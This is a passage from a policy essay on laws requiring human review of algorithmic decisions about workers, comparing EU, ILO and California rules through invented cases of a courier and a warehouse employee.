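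A company without such a person must give notice before it uses the system, explain on request how the system reached its decision, and normally let people opt out. It can refuse an opt-out if it offers an appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision. It can also refuse one for some hiring and work-allocation tools that work as intended and don't discriminate unlawfully. The rules therefore reflect respect for the worker's choice, though the company usually decides whether a person makes the decision or reviews it afterwards.

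Regulations from California's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, apply discrimination law to automated systems, including those used in hiring. Someone who suffers discrimination can sue for damages under that law. Complying with SB 947's notice rules does not excuse a company from these regulations.

### Would the reviewer who approves almost everything be enough?

Laws differ greatly in how they treat a reviewer whose employer gives her two minutes per file and who approves nearly every dismissal or account closure the software proposes.

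| Law | Does her approval count? | Consequence if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not, after the Uber ruling | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies |
| Platform Work Directive | Doubtful, since she cannot oversee effectively in two minutes | Fines up to the GDPR maximum, and redress for the worker |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Not if she lacks the competence, authority or support to do the job | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
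| UK rules | Probably not, because her involvement is not meaningful | The employer must offer safeguards but may still automate |
| SB 947, from July 2027 | Possibly, if she checks the data behind the output | $500 per violation and possible court orders |
| California privacy rules | No, unless she analyses the output and other relevant facts | The worker can opt out or appeal to a person |

### Ines in Italy and in Germany

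If Ines delivers in Italy, which has implemented the directive, a person at the platform must decide whether to close her account. The platform must give her written reasons by the day the closure takes effect. A message that mentions only the terms of service would not be enough, so she should learn about the three complaints and the location trace. She can then tell the contact person about the misplaced door.

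If she also asks for a formal review, the platform has two weeks to reply. At the €250 a week estimated earlier for a courier in France, she could lose €500 while she waits. If the closure infringed her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of "the adoption of the decision". It is unclear whether the "decision" is the original closure or the outcome of the review. If it is the closure, the deadline for correcting the mistake could pass before the deadline for replying to her.

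A platform could do better by asking for her explanation before closing the account. The directive doesn't forbid closing the account first, although a court that followed the Amsterdam ruling would notice that nobody had heard her side. The platform must also take steps to prevent the same infringement from recurring, which should include correcting the map.

If Ines delivers in Germany, she cannot yet enforce those deadlines against the platform. She can invoke Article 22 of the GDPR and argue that nobody really decided her case. She can also demand her data and an explanation of the logic, but the platform normally has a month to answer, and going to court takes much longer. She is better off if she is an employee, as some German delivery riders are, because German law requires a signed paper letter to dismiss an employee. A message in the app therefore cannot end her contract. A person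 has to sign the letter, although the signature doesn't prove that anyone considered her case.

### A warehouse employee in California

Rosa, another invented worker, packs orders at a warehouse in California. Software analyses her timecards, flags her as chronically absent, and recommends dismissal. Most of her absences were protected medical leave, which her manager recorded in a separate personnel file. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* uses a similar case to explain SB 947.

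From July 2027, the warehouse cannot dismiss Rosa on the software's recommendation alone. A manager who opens her personnel file will see the leave and must disregard the recommendation. But if the manager checks only the timecards, which show her absent on every date listed, the manager may wrongly corroborate it. The warehouse should therefore require managers to check leave records in every absence case, although the law does not specifically require this check.

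If the warehouse dismisses her anyway, it must give her the notice and name a person she can contact. She can ask for a description of her data, see that the leave is missing and complain to the Labor Commissioner. If no manager was properly involved in the decision, the privacy rules may also let her appeal to someone with the power to reverse it.

Suppose Rosa earns $20 an hour for a 40-hour week and is out of work for 13 weeks. She loses $10,400 in wages. The penalty for breaking SB 947 is $500, and most or all of it goes to the state. Her best chance of recovering her wages is to use an older right to sue employers that punish workers for taking protected leave. SB 947 may help her find out that she has that claim.

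Rosa would have different rights if the software had flagged her for packing too slowly. Since 2022, California has required large warehouses to tell workers their quotas in writing and, on request, to give them 90 days of their own speed data. An employer may not punish a worker for missing a quota that it did not disclose or that leaves no time for breaks or the toilet. She could ask a court to stop the warehouse from using such a quota, whether or not a manager had approved her dismissal.

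## What legislators and regulators must decide

California's legislators chose to set a $500 penalty for dismissing a worker without a proper review, and they chose to leave the word "primarily" undefined. Legislators elsewhere must now decide what triggers a duty of human oversight, which decisions and workers it covers, whether a person acts before or after the decision, who holds the rights, who has to prove that a review was real, and who may sue. Careless wording on any of these points lets an employer comply without changing how it treats its workers.

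### Proposals in Brussels, Geneva and Washington

The European Union may soon extend rules on algorithmic management from platforms to ordinary jobs through a Quality Jobs Act. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists this first among five areas for action, with the aim of making automated decisions "more transparent and human-centred". That aim does not specify whether a person must make any of these decisions. In August the Commission had not decided whether to propose one directive or several, according to Angene's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (2026). Castania's *In Europa serve un lavoro di qualità* reports that at the start of December the Commission was still preparing to present the proposal that month.

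The European Parliament's resolution of 17 December 2025 asked for a directive on algorithmic management that would guarantee transparency, human oversight, data protection and consultation of workers, according to Pape's *Towards a quality jobs act* (2026). The Commission promised to "respond with a legislative act", but only after consulting employers and unions (quoted in Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work, European Commission keeps its intentions vague*).

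On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions all vote, adopted Convention No. 193 on platform work. Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026) describes it as the first global treaty to set binding labour standards for gig work. It binds only the countries that ratify it. The vote was 406 to 8, with fewer than 40 abstentions, according to Littler's *ILO adopts convention governing platform workers*. Bot Populi reports that the US and New Zealand governments voted against it and that 14 others, including those of Britain, India and Japan, abstained.

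Some opponents tried to keep algorithmic management out of the ILO's 2026 convention on platform work, arguing that rules on it would intrude on private companies and their intellectual property. The US government supported them, according to the digital rights group Derechos Digitales (2026). They failed, and under the convention platform workers should have access to explanations and human review of significant automated decisions, including decisions not to pay them (Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026*).

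A No Robot Bosses Act came before the US Senate in 2023 and again in 2026. The 2023 bill would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system for decisions about workers. It would also have required independent human oversight of the system's output before an employer used it.

### Too many rules or too few

The BDA, Germany's main employers' association, thinks the EU needs no new law on AI at work. Its *AI at work* (2026) points out that the GDPR, the Platform Work Directive and the AI Act already contain overlapping duties to inform workers and supervise software, and asks for cross-references so that a firm has to comply only once. It also cites surveys in which only 37% of German companies used AI, 85% saw data protection as the biggest obstacle and 81% feared further legal restrictions.

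The complaint about duplication is fair, since a platform should be able to give couriers one document about its fraud software instead of three. The surveys are weaker evidence because they record what firms believe is holding them back. A rule about who decides on dismissals is unlikely to stop a firm from using AI to forecast demand.

Existing law also has gaps. Suppose a warehouse's software applies a fixed rule that selects workers for dismissal after three late arrivals, and a manager clicks to confirm. Neither the AI Act nor the Platform Work Directive is likely to apply, and the GDPR restricts the decision only if the manager's click was a token gesture.

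The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) wants binding rules for all workers in all sectors, modelled on the Platform Work Directive. It points out that platform workers may now have better protection than employees managed by the same kind of software. Its guiding principle is "human in command", which ETUC's *Blueprint to deliver quality jobs* explains as a right for workers to "challenge and overturn AI decisions". Taken literally, this would let Daniel reopen his own account. The ETUC presumably means that he could have a person decide his case afresh, and legislators should write that right into law instead.

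Aloisi and De Stefano also want the same minimum rights in every sector and for every technology, but they put more weight on workers' power to bargain over a system before the employer chooses it.

### What triggers the duty

The narrowest option is a duty that applies only when no human takes part in the decision. It answers the objection that nobody considered Daniel, but employers can easily avoid it. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) describes a 2018 letter in which a lawyer for Amazon told the US labour board that the company's system "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" over productivity, without supervisors' input. Amazon denied that software dismissed people and said that supervisors could override the process. If the power to override is enough to avoid the duty, a warehouse can keep such a system unchanged even if its supervisors never use that power.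 This supports Adams-Prassl's conclusion, in *The Right to a Human Decision*, that restrictions on full automation have secured neither accuracy nor dignity.

A rule that applies when an employer relies mainly on software, as in SB 947, accounts for people's tendency to defer to machines. But outsiders cannot see how much weight a manager gave to a score, so an employer can avoid the rule by calling the software one factor among several.

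It would be easier to ask what started the case. If the manager would not have opened Ines's file without the fraud flag, the law could treat the software as having contributed to the decision, however long the manager then spent on it. The platform's records would show whether the flag came before the manager opened the file. This test would also cover managers who investigate carefully, but they would already be doing what the law required.

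The broadest trigger for human review covers any decision made with support from software. The ETUC would let workers ask for human review of significant decisions made by AI or with its support. The BDA objects that algorithmic management includes shift planning and quality control programs that firms have used for decades. A broad trigger also encourages employers to add a standard paragraph to every letter saying that they may have used software, and Ines would learn nothing from that. The trigger is more useful if it applies only to serious decisions and requires the employer to say what the software contributed to each one.

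### Which decisions and which workers

A law that lists only dismissal and account closure would let the platform keep Ines's account open but stop sending her orders. A general law could prevent this as the Platform Work Directive does, by covering any decision that does as much harm as those two. Those decisions should include an employer's refusal to renew a temporary worker's contract because of a score.

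Legislators should require a human decision only where the stakes are high. Members of the European Parliament want human oversight of all workplace decisions, according to ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of ‘algorithmic management’ systems*. But if a law demanded the same oversight for a roster as for a dismissal, managers would approve a whole week's shifts with one click.

If a law protects only employees, employers can also escape it by hiring contractors. The ILO convention requires governments to take measures to classify platform workers by how they actually work, regardless of the label in their contracts. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* adds that platforms cannot avoid the convention by working through intermediaries, and that governments may not use the convention as a reason to reduce existing rights.

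The convention's definition of a platform creates another risk, though. Article 1 of the ILO's *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026* (2026) refers to a person or company that uses "automated decision-making systems" to organise or facilitate work. If a national court took this phrase to mean full automation, a company could have dispatchers click to approve each delivery and argue that it was not a platform. It would then escape the rules on pay and safety as well as those on review. Countries that ratify the convention can prevent this by stating that the phrase includes systems whose proposals people approve.

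Legislators must also decide whether to exempt small firms. The ETUC would require employers of any size that use such systems to assess their effects. Losing a job is just as serious at a firm with 12 staff, so justice and respect count against exempting small firms from the duty to hear the worker's side. But small firms have too few cases to test their reviewers, so a law could reasonably require the vendor to supply the test evidence instead.

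### Before the decision or after it

The argument from respect favours having a human decide before someone loses their job, while a utilitarian may accept later review if the employer can still undo most of the harm. The ILO convention provides for review. The Platform Work Directive does too, but it also requires a human to make the initial decision.

The ETUC also calls for a ban on using algorithmic systems for discipline, dismissal and deactivation. Read strictly, this would stop the platform from using software to detect stolen meals, even if a manager investigated every case. A manager could also evade the ban by looking at the fraud dashboard and then opening a "manual" investigation into the couriers it flagged. The ETUC adds that workers should get at least the protection of the Platform Work Directive, so its main concern may be software that makes these decisions itself. A ban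 limited to such software is easier to defend, because it still allows software to gather evidence or clear an innocent courier.

Rules on later review can be just as ineffective. The platform could close Ines's account, wait for her to complain, and have a colleague of the first reviewer read the same screen and confirm the result. *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* (2026), a legal analysis, describes the ILO's safeguard as "meaningful human review", and national legislators will need to define what makes a review meaningful. Aloisi and De Stefano call for independent review, which would exclude a colleague who answers to the same fraud manager.

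The law should also set a deadline for reviews, or make delay expensive. Suppose a platform may suspend a courier at once but must pay €250 a week until the review ends. If all 1,000 flagged couriers asked for a review and each review took two weeks, the platform would pay them €500,000 a year. If each took two days of a five-day week, it would pay €100,000. Some people will find it hard to accept that nine-tenths of this money would go to couriers whom the software had correctly flagged. But the payments would give the platform a reason to finish reviews quickly, and a utilitarian would count the couriers' gain as well as the platform's cost.

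### Rights for individuals, for unions, or for both

If the law gives rights only to individuals, each courier who delivered to Ines's building can obtain her own data, but none will see that the others had the same trouble. A union that could examine all the closures would see that they shared this problem. It could also bargain over how many complaints trigger a flag, which would give workers some protection against domination by the platform.

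Union rights alone would leave many people out. According to the ETUC's blueprint, collective bargaining covered 66% of EU workers in 2018, down from 72% in 2010. A union may also not want to pursue a worker's grievance, perhaps because other members think he is a thief. The right to a hearing should therefore belong to the individual worker.

The BDA favours collective bargaining, as do Aloisi and De Stefano, but they disagree about what should happen if employers and unions cannot agree. The BDA's *Only competitive companies can create quality jobs* (2026) argues that agreements should take precedence over new EU rules because they suit each sector better. It cites as an example the agreement on digitalisation between European employers and unions, which already includes a "human-in-control" principle. Aloisi and De Stefano want legal minimum rights as well, because without them an employer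 that prefers to have no rules can refuse to sign an agreement.

The ETUC reports that agreements on AI are still rare and that employers are reluctant to negotiate them. But it also says that employers and unions in central government have jointly asked for their European agreement on digitalisation to become binding.

A duty to consult is weaker than a duty to bargain, because an employer can fulfil the duty to consult by showing the works council some slides a week before the software goes live, when the vendor contract is already signed. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that consultation this late gives workers no real influence. The ETUC also wants employers to pay for an outside expert and set up a permanent body where managers and workers discuss new systems. Workers often know very little about the systems now used to manage them. In a Eurobarometer survey cited by the ETUC, 62% of respondents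 knew that their employer used digital technology to manage them, but only 18% had received a detailed explanation and 6% had seen the results of the automated analysis.

Aloisi and De Stefano mention an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting workers improved the quality of jobs and preserved the productivity gains from the new technology. This counts against the fear that involving workers must make firms less competitive. But three firms are a small sample, and Germany has a long tradition of works councils. Firms that join such an experiment are also probably more willing than most to listen to workers. A firm that consulted its workers only because the law required it might get different results.

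### Proving that a review was real

To show that her review was a sham, Ines would need to know how long the reviewer spent on her file, what he looked at and how many other innocent couriers he missed. Only the platform has this information. Utilitarians therefore have a reason to make the employer prove that the review was real, since that is far easier than for the worker to prove it was a sham. The rule is also just, because without it the platform could win by keeping no records.

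A duty to keep records is not enough. The platform could disable its approval button for ten minutes and offer reviewers a menu of ready-made reasons. The log would then show ten minutes and a written reason for every closure, even if the reviewer had never examined the case. The ETUC also wants labour inspectors to have the power and technical means to audit the systems themselves.

Inspectors could also run the small test for token review themselves, requiring reviewers to catch at least three of ten known errors. A reviewer who normally catches only 30% of errors would still pass about 62% of the time, so a pass would show only that the review was not a complete sham. If the employer or platform chose the cases, it could pick ten errors that anyone would notice, so the inspectors would need to choose them.

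If the reviewers failed, the law could presume that the platform's decisions were automated until the platform improved the process and passed a new test. The BDA would probably see these tests as another burden. But it also argues that weaknesses in labour inspectorates need attention and that member states should enforce existing rules properly, and testing reviewers is one way to do that.

### Who may sue, and for how much

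A right that only a public authority can enforce depends on that authority's budget and priorities. The ETUC wants workers to be able to go to court themselves or through a union, and to receive adequate compensation. The business groups that opposed California's bill feared costly lawsuits against small employers. That concern is reasonable when a firm can owe large sums for a missing form, but much less so when it has wrongly dismissed someone.

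For the invented platform, careful review costs about €59,000 more a year in working time than approving each closure after two minutes. It also leaves 36 more thieves on the platform, at a cost of €144,000. But it prevents 55 wrongful closures, which saves €16,500 in replacing couriers. Overall, the platform is about €186,000 worse off, or roughly €3,400 for each wrongful closure prevented. Careful review would therefore save the platform money only if the compensation it could expect to pay for each wrongful closure were higher than that.

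Careful review would therefore save the platform money if each wrongful closure cost it more than about €3,400 on average. If couriers who won in court received their full €15,000, about 23% of wronged couriers would have to win for the cost to reach that average. That share would be hard to reach because many couriers cannot afford a lawyer, do not know that the flag was wrong, or need to find new work quickly. Letting unions sue on behalf of many couriers at once would help.

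Many employers in the United States use contracts that require workers to take disputes to private arbitration one at a time, which can weaken a right to sue. A law that creates such a right may need to state that these clauses do not apply. A right to sue "the decision-maker" is also risky, because the employer and the vendor can each claim that the other made the decision. Aloisi and De Stefano would keep the employer responsible even when an outside company supplied the software, and would also hold the vendor responsible for flaws in the system.

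### Audits, bans, liability and collective agreements

Legislators could pursue some of the same ends without requiring a person in each case. To argue for human control, the ETUC cites the Dutch tax authority's risk-profiling systems, which used nationality among other indicators to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Between 2012 and 2019 the authority wrongly accused around 26,000 parents, and officials treated the software's output as decisive despite warnings. But the case supports audits and bans on certain data at least as strongly. An auditor could have compared accusations by nationality early on and noticed a problem that an official reading one family's file might have missed. A ban on using nationality would have removed that indicator from the systems.

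Bans are easier to enforce than rules about how carefully a person must review a decision. According to SmarterArticles, when California enacted SB 947, it also passed AB 1883, which bans AI surveillance tools that infer employees' emotions or collect data from their brains. The ETUC would extend such bans to data about workers' lives outside work and their union membership. An inspector can check whether a system receives banned data, though other information may act as a proxy for it, as a long commute can for race.

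An employer that selects and pays the auditor can manipulate the audit, for example by submitting a version of the software it doesn't use or by limiting the audit to a city where the maps are accurate. Inspectors with access to the live system could prevent both.

Strict liability would make the employer pay for every wrongful dismissal, however careful it had been. This should appeal to a utilitarian, because the employer could choose the cheapest way to avoid mistakes, whether correcting its maps or hiring reviewers. The ETUC wants the Commission to revive plans for a directive on liability for AI. But a court would still have to decide whether a dismissal was wrongful, so strict liability would move some of the human judgement there from the employer. It may also lead an employer to treat wrongful dismissals as an ordinary expense.

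| Rule | Effect for Ines, who is innocent | Effect for Daniel, who stole four meals |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | May find the faulty map, perhaps after she has lost her account | None, unless the audit also examines penalties |
| Ban on using location data to close accounts | Removes the misleading trace but leaves three complaints | May remove some of the evidence against him |
| Strict liability for wrongful closure | Gives the platform a reason to check its map and compensates her | None, because the accusation is true |
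| Collective agreement | Can require a hearing and a second map | Can set a lighter penalty for small thefts |
| Human decision before closure | Lets her explain where the entrance is | Lets him explain himself and ask for a lighter penalty |

Audits, data bans and strict liability can therefore replace human review where its only purpose is to prevent errors and they do so more cheaply. They do not give Daniel anyone to talk to. A collective agreement could do so only by requiring the platform to provide a person.
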